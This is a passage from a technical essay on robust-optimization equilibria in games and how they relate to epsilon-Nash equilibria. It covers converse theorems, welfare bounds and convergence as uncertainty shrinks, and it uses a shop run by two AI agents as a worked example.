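The Lipschitz bound depends on how distance is measured. Suppose a table has 100 payoffs, each of which could be wrong by up to r. If the distance between two tables is the largest difference in any entry, then R is r, L is 1, and the bound at full uncertainty is r. With Euclidean distance, L is still 1, but R is 10r because the distance combines all 100 errors, so the bound is ten times as large for the same game. For a reward model, it usually makes sense to treat the scores as the uncertain parameters rather than the neural network's weights, since a small change in the weights can change the scores a great deal.

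Both bounds fall steadily as δ falls, although the opportunity cost itself need not.

### The converse theorem

Conversely, every epsilon-Nash equilibrium of a nominal game is a robust-optimization equilibrium of some robust game with that nominal game (Theorem 4 of Crespi and colleagues; Theorem 5 in their 2020 preprint).

They prove it by making each player suspicious of every strategy except the one in s*. Player i's payoff is the nominal payoff minus an unknown penalty αᵢ if the player departs from s*ᵢ, and simply the nominal payoff otherwise. The penalty has a nominal value of 0 and could be as high as ε. In the worst case it is ε, so for every alternative s′ᵢ,

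ρᵢ(s*ᵢ, s*₋ᵢ) = u⁰ᵢ(s*ᵢ, s*₋ᵢ) ≥ u⁰ᵢ(s′ᵢ, s*₋ᵢ) − ε = ρᵢ(s′ᵢ, s*₋ᵢ).

The inequality in the middle is the definition of an epsilon-Nash equilibrium, and the outer terms show that s*ᵢ is a worst-case best reply.

The logic is sound, but the penalty is strange because it applies in full to any departure from s*ᵢ, however slight. This makes the payoff discontinuous, which violates an assumption that Crespi and colleagues make from their existence theorem onwards. If s* is mixed, the penalty also cannot come from uncertainty about the payoff table. For example, no set of tables could produce the same penalty for a 51:49 coin as for always showing heads, but no penalty for a fair coin.

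A smoother construction avoids both problems. Let Kᵢ be player i's nominal payoff at s*, and suppose the player regards every payoff function of the form

(1 − α)u⁰ᵢ + αKᵢ, with α between 0 and 1,

as possible. At α = 0 the payoffs are nominal. At α = 1 the player receives Kᵢ whatever anyone does. The worst-case payoff is the lower of u⁰ᵢ and Kᵢ, so no strategy guarantees more than Kᵢ, and s*ᵢ guarantees exactly that against s*₋ᵢ. These payoffs vary continuously with α, and they are quasi-concave in the player's own action whenever the nominal ones are.

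Take the 1-Nash equilibrium in which both agents in the shop toss fair coins. To make its coin toss a worst-case best reply, the buying agent only has to suspect that every order might be worth 6.5, its average in that profile, regardless of the order's size and of what the warehouse agent does. Always ordering large has a nominal value of 7.5 against the warehouse agent's coin toss, but it guarantees only 6.5, no more than the buying agent's own coin does. (The agent is then indifferent between the two. Adding a few more tables to the set would make it strictly prefer the coin.)

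This construction works for epsilon of any size, so every profile of every game, however unstable, is a robust-optimization equilibrium for some uncertainty set.

Suppose an observer knows only that a player who deviates alone from the equilibrium has a shortfall of at most r. Together, the bound and the theorem show that the profiles consistent with this size of uncertainty, when its shape is unknown, are exactly the r-Nash equilibria of the nominal game. By the bound, a profile at which some player could gain more than r by deviating can't be a robust equilibrium. Every other profile can be one, because the uncertainty set in the converse construction never creates a shortfall larger than the player's deviation gain, which is at most r.

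### Does caution explain approximate equilibrium?

Game theorists have usually explained why a player would forgo a gain of epsilon by the cost of finding a better strategy or switching to it, as Roy Radner did in 1980 and Huw Dixon did in 1987. Crespi and colleagues argue that their converse theorem provides a different motive, aversion to uncertainty. In this account, the player has found a better strategy and could switch to it at no cost, but does not trust the payoff estimates that make it look better.

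This explanation is convincing for the buying agent. Data on large orders is scarce whatever the agent does, and that scarcity is a reason to distrust exactly the scores that the agent distrusts.

Crespi and colleagues also propose robust games as a way to choose among epsilon-Nash equilibria. A game typically has infinitely many of them, and in applied work the one that researchers report depends on their algorithm and its settings. Once the uncertainty sets are fixed, the theory does discriminate. Take a profile whose largest deviation gain is exactly ε. Theorem 7 covers two cases:

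- If every player's opportunity cost is below ε, at least one player could switch to its worst-case best reply and raise both its worst-case and its nominal payoff. Caution cannot justify such a profile.
- If some player's opportunity cost is above ε, that player could raise its worst-case payoff by switching, but only by accepting a lower nominal payoff. The player is being less cautious than its uncertainty set implies.

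With the shop's actual uncertainty set, the coin-tossing profile belongs to the second case. Always ordering small would raise the buying agent's worst-case payoff from 4.5 to 5.5 and lower its nominal payoff from 6.5 to 5.5. A robust buying agent would therefore not toss the coin.

The converse theorem does not specify the set, so it can justify the coin toss as readily as the small order. Because it supplies a motive for every profile, it gives no reason to expect one profile rather than another. In their preprint, Crespi and colleagues call it "reassuring" to have a theoretical justification for whichever equilibrium the algorithm happens to compute, but they would have had the same justification for any other output.

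Knowing that play is an epsilon-Nash equilibrium may not be enough to predict it either. Awasthi, Balcan and colleagues note in *On nash-equilibria of approximation-stable games* that when a game's epsilon-equilibria are far from its exact equilibria, predicting play may be impossible even in principle.

Economists sometimes choose among a game's equilibria by perturbing the game slightly and keeping only the equilibria that survive. In *Epsilon-equilibria of perturbed games*, Jackson, Rodríguez and Tan (2012) prove that for any equilibrium and any sequence of perturbations, the perturbed games have approximate equilibria that converge to the original equilibrium. The perturbation therefore eliminates an equilibrium only if players choose exact best replies. The theorem concerns Bayesian games, but it suggests a further objection to selection by robust games, which assumes that players maximize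 their worst-case payoffs exactly.

The explanation can be tested when the uncertainty set comes from something other than the behaviour being explained, such as the number of comparisons behind each score. Suppose the shop had enough data to show that its scores for large orders were off by at most 0.5 points. If the buying agent still ordered small with full shelves, it would be giving up a nominal gain of 1 when the shortfall was only 0.5, so caution about payoffs could not be the reason.

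## What a small epsilon does not guarantee

In the shop, epsilon was small, but play was far from the nominal equilibrium and each agent had lost more than epsilon. The game with seven robust equilibria is small enough to work through in full, and it shows how much epsilon, the distance from the nominal equilibrium and the agents' losses can differ.

### Caution on both sides

In that game, each player picks a number between 0 and 1.8, and a player who picks x against an opponent's y receives (1 + α(1 − x) − y)x. The nominal value of α is 0.6, and at full uncertainty it can be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.8. The choices can be read as the quantities that two competing firms produce, and the bracket as the profit per unit, which falls when either firm produces more.

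With α at 0.6, the best reply to y is

B(y) = (1.6 − y)/1.2,

or 0 if y is above 1.6. The two players' best replies meet only where both choose 1.6/2.2, about 0.727, and each then earns 0.317. Payoffs are quadratic in a player's own choice, so a player whose choice is a distance d from its best reply forgoes 0.6d². This makes deviation gains easy to calculate.

At uncertainty level δ, the lowest possible α is 0.6 − 0.5δ, which is the worst case for any choice below 1. When both players plan for this worst case, there is a symmetric robust equilibrium in which each chooses (1.6 − 0.5δ)/(2.2 − δ).

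| δ | Each player's choice | Epsilon | Linear bound (0.288δ) | Nominal payoff | Payoff lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.727 | 0 | 0 | 0.317 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.738 | 0.0002 | 0.029 | 0.309 | 0.008 |
| 0.5 | 0.794 | 0.009 | 0.144 | 0.262 | 0.056 |
| 1 | 0.917 | 0.072 | 0.288 | 0.122 | 0.195 |

The linear bound holds but is loose. It is four times the actual epsilon at full uncertainty and more than a hundred times at δ = 0.1. Epsilon is largest at full uncertainty, but even there it is well below the payoff each player has lost.

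The reason is that both players are cautious. A low α shrinks the bonus for staying below 1, so each player chooses more than it otherwise would, and this hurts the other. Write V(y) for the highest nominal payoff available against y, u⁰ for the nominal payoff, y⁰ for the other player's choice at the nominal equilibrium, and (x*, y*) for the choices at the robust one. A player's total loss is

[V(y⁰) − V(y*)] + [V(y*) − u⁰(x*, y*)].

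The first bracket is the loss caused by the other player's change of strategy. Epsilon limits only the second, which is the player's own deviation gain. At full uncertainty the first is 0.123 and the second is 0.072. At δ = 0.1 they are 0.0078 and 0.0002, so nearly all of the loss comes from the other player.

Epsilon is a worse guide to the payoff lost when uncertainty is low. A player that narrowly misses its best reply loses very little by doing so, because that loss depends on the square of the distance, whereas the harm from the other player's move is roughly proportional to the size of that move. The payoff lost is 2.7 times epsilon at δ = 1, 6 times at δ = 0.5 and 34 times at δ = 0.1.

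Caution can also leave both players better off, and Crespi and colleagues point out that their theorems don't rule this out. In one example, two firms produce quantities q and q′, and the first earns (2 − 0.4q′ − bq)q, with the second's profit defined the same way. The nominal b is 0.6, but it could be as high as 0.8. At the nominal equilibrium, each firm produces 1.25 and earns 0.94. If both plan for b = 0.8, each produces 1 and earns 1 at the nominal b. Epsilon is 0.067, so either firm could earn still more by expanding alone, but both already earn more than at the nominal equilibrium because both produce less. Caution made the players choose more in the game above and makes them choose less here, and epsilon doesn't distinguish the two cases.

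### The other six equilibria

At full uncertainty the first game has three more equilibria, each with a mirror image in which the players swap roles.

| Choices | Nominal payoffs | Deviation gains | Epsilon | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.917 and 0.917 | 0.122 and 0.122 | 0.072 and 0.072 | 0.072 | 0.244 |
| 1 and 0.5 | 0.500 and 0.150 | 0.004 and 0 | 0.004 | 0.650 |
| 1.088 and 0.059 | 0.967 and 0.028 | 0.023 and 0.081 | 0.081 | 0.995 |
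| 1.125 and 0 | 1.041 and 0 | 0.026 and 0.094 | 0.094 | 1.041 |

In the last row, the cautious player stays out by choosing 0, because any positive choice against its rival's 1.125 would lose money if α were 0.1. It gives up a nominal payoff of 0.094, while its rival earns more than three times the nominal equilibrium payoff.

The profile with choices of 1 and 0.5 has by far the smallest epsilon. Against 1, the other player's payoff is α(1 − x)x, which is highest at x = 0.5 for every positive α, so that player cannot gain by moving. The player at 1 could gain only 0.004 by moving to its nominal best reply of 0.917, but stays at 1 because α has no effect on its payoff there. Choosing 1 is a worst-case best reply whenever the lowest possible α is 0.5 or less, so the profile is a robust equilibrium, with the same epsilon, for every δ of at least 0.2.

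Yet the profile is far from the nominal equilibrium. One player's choice is 0.27 too high and the other's is 0.23 too low, and the second player's payoff has fallen from 0.317 to 0.150. The symmetric robust equilibrium at full uncertainty is closer, with both choices 0.19 too high, even though its epsilon is 17 times as large.

Now suppose the players stop being cautious and take turns switching to their nominal best replies. The player at 1 moves to 0.917, the player at 0.5 moves up to 0.569, the first moves down to 0.859, and so on until both reach 0.727. No single move raises the mover's payoff by more than 0.0042. But by the end, the player who started at 0.5 has more than doubled its payoff, mainly because its rival has moved down. So even when no player can gain much from a single move, a profile can be far from where a series of such moves would lead.

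### From epsilon to distance

Epsilon does limit distance in this particular game, because a player's best reply moves by only five sixths as much as the other player's choice. If no player can gain more than ε, each choice is within √(ε/0.6) of a best reply. Let D be the larger of the two players' distances from the nominal equilibrium. Then

D ≤ √(ε/0.6) + (5/6)D, and so D ≤ 6√(ε/0.6).

For the profile with choices of 1 and 0.5, this gives a limit of 0.5, while the actual distance is 0.27. Because of the square root, epsilon has to be below about 0.00017 to ensure that both players are within 0.1 of the nominal equilibrium.

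In other games, players can be at an epsilon-equilibrium with no exact equilibrium close by, as *A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games* (2011) warns. The simplest reason is that an agent may be nearly indifferent between its actions. If two actions are worth 5 and 5.001, an agent that always takes the worse one loses only 0.001, but its strategy is as different as possible from the best one.

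For any fixed finite game, a small enough epsilon forces play close to some Nash equilibrium, but that epsilon may have to be extremely small. Etessami and Yannakakis (2010), in *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria and Other Fixed Points*, proved that in three-player games, an epsilon-Nash equilibrium can be almost as far as possible from the game's only Nash equilibrium even when epsilon is doubly exponentially small in the size of the game. Distance is the largest difference in the probability of any action, so an action that a player almost always uses in one profile may be almost absent from the other. A doubly exponentially small number is one like 1 divided by 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which at n = 10 is already below 10⁻³⁰⁸, a far finer precision than any reward model could achieve.

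The problem is less severe in two-player games. Etessami and Yannakakis show that for any desired distance, some epsilon with a reasonably short binary expansion is small enough to guarantee that every epsilon-equilibrium lies within that distance of a Nash equilibrium. That epsilon can still be tiny, since a hundred binary digits are enough to write 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

A developer who needs play to be close to a Nash equilibrium therefore has to prove something more about the game. *Nash Equilibria in Perturbation Resilient Games* (2010) defines a condition under which a single Nash equilibrium lies within a distance Δ of every epsilon-equilibrium. The best-reply calculation shows that the worked example has this property, with Δ about 7.7√ε.

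### Total welfare

Designers may not mind which equilibrium the agents reach as long as the total payoff is high. The price of anarchy measures how much self-interested play can reduce that total, by comparing the total at the worst equilibrium with the best total any profile could achieve. Many of the known bounds on it still hold when the equilibrium is only approximate.

Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, showed that a large number of these bounds have the same proof. Let W(s) be total welfare at profile s, which must be at least the sum of the players' payoffs, and let o be a profile that maximizes it. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for every s,

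Σ uᵢ(oᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ λW(o) − μW(s).

Roughgarden's basic definition requires this inequality to hold for every profile o, but one optimal profile is enough for the bounds. Each term on the left is player i's payoff from switching to its part of the optimum while the others stay at s. The inequality requires these payoffs to add up to a reasonable amount unless welfare at s is already high.

Now let s be an epsilon-Nash equilibrium with k players. None of them can gain more than ε by switching to its part of the optimum, so

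W(s) ≥ Σ uᵢ(s) ≥ Σ uᵢ(oᵢ, s₋ᵢ) − kε ≥ λW(o) − μW(s) − kε.

Rearranging, for μ above −1,

W(s) ≥ λ/(1 + μ) · W(o) − kε/(1 + μ).

The first term is the usual guarantee for exact equilibria, and the second is the loss due to approximation. Roughgarden derives the equivalent inequality for costs, with the sum of the players' actual gains in place of kε. For a robust equilibrium, welfare therefore depends on the sum of the opportunity costs, whereas the theorem on epsilon uses only the largest.

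The factor k is unavoidable, because if k players make unrelated decisions and each forgoes ε, total welfare falls by exactly kε. Whether this matters depends on how welfare grows with k. A thousand agents who each produce about 1 and forgo 0.01 lose at most about 1% of the total. If they instead share a single resource worth 1, the penalty could be as large as 10, which is more than the resource is worth, so the bound is useless to the designer. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), a set of lectures, describes the loss in the guarantee as an additive O(ε) term, a notation that hides constants such as k.

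The divisor 1 + μ matters just as much. In valid utility games, which include some models of firms choosing where to build facilities, λ and μ are both 1, so an epsilon-Nash equilibrium achieves at least half the best total, minus kε/2. But μ can be negative, which makes the divisor less than 1. Suppose that two agents each decide whether to record what they learn in a shared log. Recording adds 0.01 to the agent's own payoff and 10 to the other's. In the only Nash equilibrium, both record and achieve the best possible total, 20.02. If each agent suspects that recording might instead lower its own payoff by 0.01, neither records and the total is 0, even though epsilon is 0.01.

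This game is smooth, with λ about 0.001 and μ about −0.999. Because λ/(1 + μ) is 1, exact equilibria are guaranteed to achieve optimal welfare. The penalty for approximate play is 2 × 0.01 divided by about 0.001, or 20.02, which equals the game's entire optimal welfare. A good price of anarchy therefore does not by itself guarantee good welfare under approximate play. Designers also need to compare how much each agent's actions affect the others with how much they affect the agent's own payoff.

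Roughgarden also gives bounds that do not depend on the number of players, but they require a relative epsilon, meaning that no player can improve its payoff by more than a given proportion. In valid utility games where each player gets at least 90% of what its best deviation would give, total welfare is at least 47% of the optimum. The bounds for robust games are additive, and converting them to relative bounds works badly for players with low payoffs. In the worked example, the player who stays out earns 0 and could have earned 0.094, so it gets 0% of what its best deviation would give.

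### Where the welfare bounds stop

The worked example isn't smooth. Its highest nominal total welfare is 1.067, with one player choosing 1.33 and the other 0. If the second player instead chooses 1.8, the first player's payoff from choosing 1.33 is −1.33. No positive λ satisfies the smoothness inequality both when the first player's original choice was 0 (total welfare 0.94) and when it was 1.8 (total welfare −4.61). The nominal equilibrium achieves 59% of the optimum, and the symmetric robust equilibrium at full uncertainty achieves 23%. The equilibrium with the largest epsilon achieves 98%, by leaving almost everything to one player.

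Smoothness also requires the designers' objective to count only harm that the players bear. *When Smoothness is Not Enough* (2019) points out that the method does not apply if the players' costs add up to less than the social cost at even one outcome. If two shop agents save money by annoying customers, and neither agent's reward counts the annoyance, these bounds do not apply to the welfare the owners care about.

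Some games have good bounds for exact equilibria that rely on a different kind of proof. In Roughgarden's example, players build links to form a network and suffer infinite cost if it is disconnected. Combining the links one player builds in the optimum with everyone else's current links can disconnect the network, so no finite λ and μ work. The known bounds instead use deviations tailored to what the other players do at equilibrium. Approximate equilibria of such games may still be efficient, but showing this requires a separate proof.

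Caution sometimes improves welfare. In *Congestion Games with Distance-Based Strict Uncertainty* (2014), players choose among resources, such as roads, that become slower with use, and plan for the worst congestion they consider possible. If a road's travel time is at + b when t drivers use it, a driver who plans for twice as many drivers acts as if the travel time were 2at + b. One more driver also raises everyone's total travel time by this amount, so drivers who plan this way reach the social optimum, as they would under a well-designed toll.

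These bounds apply to agents that have settled on a profile, but small errors can do more damage while agents are still adjusting. *The price of uncertainty for social consensus* (Bai and Sun, 2025) studies n agents in a network who each choose one of two colours and try to match most of their neighbours. An adversary decides who moves next and can distort each agent's count of its neighbours by a factor of up to 1 + ε. Each mistaken move looks nearly harmless to the agent making it, but it also changes the counts that the agent's neighbours see. As long as ε is not too small relative to n, the number of mismatched neighbours can grow over a long sequence of moves by a factor of order ε²n², which is a million for 10,000 agents and errors of 10%.

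## What happens as the uncertainty shrinks

Suppose the shop's owners collect more data on large orders, so that the possible error in those scores falls from 4 points towards 0. At uncertainty level δ, a large order is worth at least 7 − 4δ with full shelves and at least 8 − 4δ with cleared space. We can find the robust equilibria in pure strategies by comparing these values with the 6 and 5 that a small order scores.

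| Level of uncertainty | Possible error | Robust equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| δ above 0.75 | more than 3 points | small order, full shelves |
| δ from 0.25 to 0.75 | 1 to 3 points | small order, full shelves; large order, cleared space |
| δ below 0.25 | less than 1 point | large order, cleared space |

As the uncertainty shrinks, epsilon at the cautious profile stays at 1 for as long as that profile is an equilibrium. When δ drops below 0.25, the profile stops being an equilibrium and only the nominal equilibrium is left. A guarantee about what happens near δ = 0 can therefore give little information about larger values of δ.

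### Epsilon falls to zero

Assume that each player's payoff is jointly continuous in the uncertain parameters and everyone's strategies, and that all the sets involved are closed and bounded. The payoff is then uniformly continuous, so for any η > 0 there is a distance d such that moving the parameters by less than d changes the payoff by less than η, whatever strategies the players use. When δ is small enough, every possible parameter value lies within d of the nominal one. Every strategy's shortfall is then below η and, by the earlier bound, so is epsilon.

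This holds for every robust equilibrium, without requiring concavity or uniqueness. Yet Crespi and colleagues warn that a player's opportunity cost of uncertainty need not be continuous at δ = 0, and they add in their preprint that it might not converge to zero even when the other players' actions stay fixed. Which claim is right depends on whether payoffs are continuous in the uncertain parameters. For example, a gamble might pay 0.9 if α is exactly 0 and −0.1 otherwise, with a nominal α of 0. For every positive δ, the player prefers a sure payoff of 0 and forgoes a nominal 0.9. But the standing assumptions of Crespi and colleagues rule out such payoffs, so under those assumptions the cost does go to zero.

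The gap between worst-case play and Nash equilibrium need not shrink steadily as the uncertainty does. Suppose α is nominally 0 and lies between −δ and δ, with δ = 1 at full uncertainty. Action A yields a reward of 1 − min(0.6, 6|α|) and action B yields 0.5 − 0.5|α|. At δ = 0.5, A guarantees 0.4 and B guarantees 0.25, so the player picks A, which is also its nominal best reply. At δ = 0.1, A still guarantees only 0.4 while B guarantees 0.45, so the player switches to B and gives up 0.5 in nominal reward.

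If payoffs are linear in the parameters and the other players' strategies stay fixed, a player's nominal payoff never falls as the uncertainty level δ shrinks. The worst-case payoff of a strategy s is u⁰(s) − δD₁(s), where u⁰(s) is the nominal payoff and D₁(s) is the shortfall at full uncertainty. A smaller δ puts less weight on the shortfall and relatively more on the nominal payoff. At equilibrium, however, the other players' strategies also change with δ.

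### How fast it falls

The linear bound, ε ≤ δM, is often too loose for smooth games, where the loss from missing a best reply depends on the square of the distance from it. If that distance is proportional to δ, then ε is proportional to δ².

Suppose each player's action is a number and payoffs are linear in the uncertain parameters. Let the nominal payoff curve downwards in the player's own action, with a second derivative of −m or lower, and let D₁ change by at most L per unit of that action. Write b for the nominal best reply, s* for the action at the robust equilibrium and d for the distance between them. The sharper bound on epsilon then gives

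(m/2)d² ≤ u⁰(b) − u⁰(s*) ≤ δ[D₁(b) − D₁(s*)] ≤ δLd.

Comparing the two ends gives d ≤ 2δL/m, and so

ε ≤ 2L²δ²/m.

In the game with seven robust equilibria, m is 1.2 and L is 0.5 over the relevant range, so ε is at most 0.42δ². At δ = 0.1 this bound is 0.004, a third of the best linear bound. At the symmetric equilibrium the exact value of ε is 0.104δ²/(2.2 − δ)², which is even smaller.

Epsilon can shrink more slowly in games with mixed strategies. In matching pennies with stakes of 1, suppose the player who wants the coins to match might receive up to δ less than expected when both show heads. The opponent then shows heads with probability 2/(4 − δ), slightly more than half, to keep this player indifferent between heads and tails in the worst case. Under the nominal payoffs, the matching player could gain δ/(4 − δ) by always showing heads. Epsilon is therefore about δ/4 when δ is small,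 so halving the uncertainty only halves epsilon.

Crespi and colleagues suggest in their preprint that when uncertainty is low, the opportunity cost, epsilon, closely approximates what a player loses by being at the robust equilibrium instead of the corresponding Nash equilibrium. This is generally wrong in smooth games, because the harm from other players' changes of strategy usually falls only in proportion to δ, while epsilon falls faster. The ratio of the loss to epsilon therefore grows without limit as δ falls. In the game with seven equilibria, it is already 34 at δ = 0.1.

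*Bayesian Distributionally Robust Nash Equilibrium and Its Application* (2024) directly bounds the distance between equilibria in a related model, where players are unsure of a probability distribution. If the true distribution can lie within a radius r of the estimate, the distance is at most a constant times r^(1/(2ν)), where a player's loss grows like the distance to the power ν. The last step of the proof requires ν to be below 1, but ν is 2 at a smooth interior optimum, so the bound does not cover the games above.

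### Every limit is a Nash equilibrium

Take a sequence of uncertainty levels that falls to zero and a robust equilibrium sᵏ at each level, and suppose these profiles converge to some profile s̄. Each one is an εₖ-Nash equilibrium of the nominal game, so for every player i and every alternative s′ᵢ,

u⁰ᵢ(sᵏ) ≥ u⁰ᵢ(s′ᵢ, sᵏ₋ᵢ) − εₖ.

As k grows, εₖ goes to zero, and by continuity the inequality becomes u⁰ᵢ(s̄) ≥ u⁰ᵢ(s′ᵢ, s̄₋ᵢ) in the limit. So s̄ is a nominal Nash equilibrium.

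Because the strategy sets are closed and bounded, every such sequence has a convergent subsequence. So for any positive distance d, every robust equilibrium lies within d of some nominal Nash equilibrium once δ is small enough. If the nominal game has only one equilibrium, the robust equilibria all converge to it or disappear as δ shrinks. In the game with seven robust equilibria, the six asymmetric ones are gone once δ falls below 0.2.

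The argument doesn't establish how small δ has to be, and the three-player games of Etessami and Yannakakis show that the required epsilon can be extremely small. Robust equilibria end up near Nash equilibria as δ shrinks, but some Nash equilibria have no robust equilibria near them.

For example, suppose two agents each choose a format for exchanging data. They gain something only if both choose format A.

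| | Other uses A | Other uses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Uses A** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Uses B** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Both agents using B is a Nash equilibrium, since neither gains by switching alone. Now suppose each agent's payoff when both use B could be off by up to δ points in either direction. Its worst-case value is then −δ, so A has a strictly better worst case than B whatever the other agent does. For every positive δ, the only robust equilibrium is therefore both agents using A.

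The result reverses if the agents know the value of both using B but are unsure what happens when they use A alone. Switching from B to A then risks a loss of δ, so both using B is a robust equilibrium at every δ, and each agent strictly prefers to keep using B. Even when the uncertainty is tiny, the equilibrium the agents can approach depends on which payoffs are uncertain.

### Equilibria that survive small changes

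The simplest way to rule out equilibria as fragile as this one is to require a strict equilibrium, at which any player who deviates does worse. Suppose that in a finite game every switch to another action lowers the player's payoff by at least g. If no payoff can be off by more than g/2, no error can reverse the comparison. The profile is then an equilibrium under every payoff function in the set, and therefore an ex post equilibrium and a robust one. In the shop, the smallest such loss at the nominal equilibrium is the buying agent's 3 points, which guarantees that the equilibrium survives errors of up to 1.5. It survives errors of up to 3, because only one of the two scores being compared is uncertain.

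Strictness excludes every mixed equilibrium, including the only equilibrium of matching pennies. In 1962, Wu and Jiang proposed a weaker condition. An equilibrium is essential if every game with nearly the same payoffs has an equilibrium close to it, though not necessarily the same one. The equilibrium in which both agents use B is not essential. *Essential Stationary Equilibria of Mean Field Games with Finite State and Action Space* (2020) proves that, in a class of games with very large populations of players, almost all games, in a topological sense, have only essential equilibria. The proof uses the fact that limits of equilibria are equilibria, so the set of equilibria can change abruptly only at exceptional games.

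A stronger result holds for regular equilibria, where the equations that define the equilibrium are non-degenerate. The implicit function theorem then applies, so after a small smooth change in payoffs there is exactly one equilibrium nearby, and it moves smoothly. *Local Nash Equilibria are Isolated, Strict Local Nash Equilibria* (2020) proves a result of this kind for local equilibria in smooth two-player zero-sum games, at which no player gains from a small deviation.

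These results assume smooth payoffs, but worst-case payoffs in robust games often have kinks where the worst parameter changes. If the same parameter stays worst throughout a neighbourhood of the equilibrium, there is no kink nearby and the smooth theory applies. This is the case in the game with seven equilibria for choices below 1.

Uniqueness can also persist. *Is Having a Unique Equilibrium Robust?* (2009) recounts Jansen's 1981 result that if a finite two-player game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, so does every game with a sufficiently similar payoff table. The shop is consistent with this result, since one payoff table is the worst for all strategies and the equilibrium is unique for every δ below 0.25. The result does not extend to symmetric equilibria of symmetric games without a further condition, which matters to anyone who trains copies of one agent and looks only for equilibria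 in which they all behave alike.

These results do not provide a rule for choosing an equilibrium that varies continuously with the game across all games. *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* establishes a continuous choice of approximate Nash equilibria only locally, because the average of two such equilibria need not be another. It establishes a global continuous choice for correlated equilibria, in which players act on signals from a mediator, because the average of two correlated equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium.

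### Following one equilibrium down

Developers may want to know whether the equilibrium their agents have reached will turn gradually into a Nash equilibrium as data improve. To address this, Crespi and colleagues define the Nash counterpart of a robust equilibrium at level δ̄ as a nominal equilibrium connected to it by a continuous path, with one robust equilibrium at each level from δ̄ down to 0. They say that a robust equilibrium with a Nash counterpart converges "smoothly", but the path only has to be continuous and can have corners.

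Their Theorem 5 (Theorem 6 in the preprint) gives sufficient conditions. Besides the usual continuity and convexity assumptions, it requires that:

- the robust equilibrium is unique at every level of uncertainty below δ̄;
- each player's payoff is strictly concave in its own action, either for every possible parameter value or in worst-case terms at every level up to δ̄.

Strict concavity gives each player a single worst-case best reply, which varies continuously with δ and the others' actions. As δ approaches some level δ′, the corresponding equilibria have at least one limit point, and any limit point is an equilibrium at δ′. If there is only one equilibrium at δ′, they converge to it, so the path is continuous. That last step uses only continuity and uniqueness, so strict concavity is not essential. Uniqueness is the demanding requirement, and Crespi and colleagues guarantee it by adapting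 conditions that Rosen gave in 1965.

Theorem 6 (7 in the preprint) applies to a robust equilibrium that has a Nash counterpart. If the nominal payoffs are continuous, or if all payoffs are concave in the uncertain parameters, the opportunity cost goes to zero along the continuous path to that counterpart. So for any ε > 0, there is a positive level of uncertainty at which some robust equilibrium is also an ε-Nash equilibrium of the nominal game. The theorem adds nothing under joint continuity, because ε then goes to zero at every robust equilibrium, with or without a counterpart. It is useful when payoffs jump as the parameters change but a continuous path still exists.

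The shop's cautious equilibrium has no Nash counterpart. It is the only equilibrium when δ is above 0.75, and it disappears when δ falls below 0.25. If the agents stay at their current equilibrium for as long as it exists, their behaviour depends on history as well as on the data. Agents that start out very uncertain keep ordering small until the possible error falls below 1 point, while agents that start out confident keep ordering large until it rises above 3 points. With a possible error of 2 points, two otherwise identical shops could therefore place different orders because their agents started with different levels of uncertainty.

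### Two cautious firms

Crespi and colleagues study the same problem in a Cournot duopoly, the model behind the earlier example of two firms that both gained from caution. A firm that produces q while its rival produces q′ earns

(a − γq′ − bq)q.

Now γ, the effect of the rival's output on profit per unit, is uncertain as well as b, the effect of the firm's own. The uncertainty set is a line segment running from high b and low γ to low b and high γ. The worst case is high b for a firm that produces a lot compared with its rival, and high γ for a firm that produces little. In between, a firm can hedge by keeping its output in a fixed ratio to its rival's, so over that range it produces more when its rival produces more, whereas in the nominal game it always produces less.

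If b has the wider range, there is only one robust equilibrium, and it converges to the Nash equilibrium. If the ranges are equally wide, the robust equilibria fill an interval that shrinks to the Nash equilibrium. If γ has the wider range, a symmetric equilibrium corresponding to the Nash equilibrium exists at every level of uncertainty. Above a threshold δ*, two more equilibria appear, in which one firm produces more than the other.

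Write b₀ and γ₀ for the nominal values, b_L for the lowest b at full uncertainty and γ_H for the highest γ. The proof in the preprint shows that asymmetric equilibria require the highest γ at level δ to exceed twice the lowest b at that level:

(1 − δ)γ₀ + δγ_H > 2[(1 − δ)b₀ + δb_L].

In other words, a firm that fears a high γ must cut its output by more than one unit for each extra unit its rival produces. Solving for δ gives the threshold

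δ* = (2b₀ − γ₀) / (2b₀ − γ₀ + γ_H − 2b_L).

The formula printed in the paper has γ_H − 2b_L in the numerator, which gives 1 − δ* instead of δ*. In the paper's illustration, a is 2, b₀ is 0.6, b ranges from 0.34 to 0.8 and γ from 0 to 0.79. The caption gives b₀ twice, as 0.6 and 0.4, and the second value is presumably γ₀. With these values, the printed formula puts the threshold at 0.12, but the correct value is 0.8/0.91, or about 0.88. At δ = 0.5, a firm that fears a high γ cuts output by only 0.63 units for each extra unit its rival produces, and the symmetric equilibrium is the only one.

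| | Outputs | Nominal profits | Epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 1.25 and 1.25 | 0.94 and 0.94 | 0 |
| Symmetric, δ = 1 | 1.36 and 1.36 | 0.87 and 0.87 | 0.013 |
| Asymmetric, δ = 1 | 1.69 and 0.98 | 1.00 and 0.72 | 0.072 |
| Asymmetric, δ just above 0.88 | 1.70 and 0.99 | 0.99 and 0.72 | 0.080 |

(With these numbers the nominal point lies slightly off the segment, although the model requires it to belong to the uncertainty set. Setting γ₀ to 0.343 puts it on the segment and moves the threshold only to 0.89.)

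As soon as the asymmetric equilibria exist, one firm produces 72% more than the other, so they do not branch off gradually from the symmetric one. An analyst who estimates δ at 0.87 would predict two equal firms, but with an estimate of 0.89 could not rule out a dominant firm. Crespi and colleagues report that the opportunity cost at the asymmetric equilibria falls along with uncertainty, but at these values that is true only of the smaller firm. The larger firm's opportunity cost rises from 0.072 to 0.080 as δ falls towards the threshold below which the equilibrium disappears.

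### Equilibria that do not move at all

Lotidis and colleagues set a stricter standard than Wu and Jiang. They call an equilibrium strategically robust if the same profile remains an equilibrium in every sufficiently similar game. Their main results concern games with a continuum of actions and depend heavily on how "similar" is defined.

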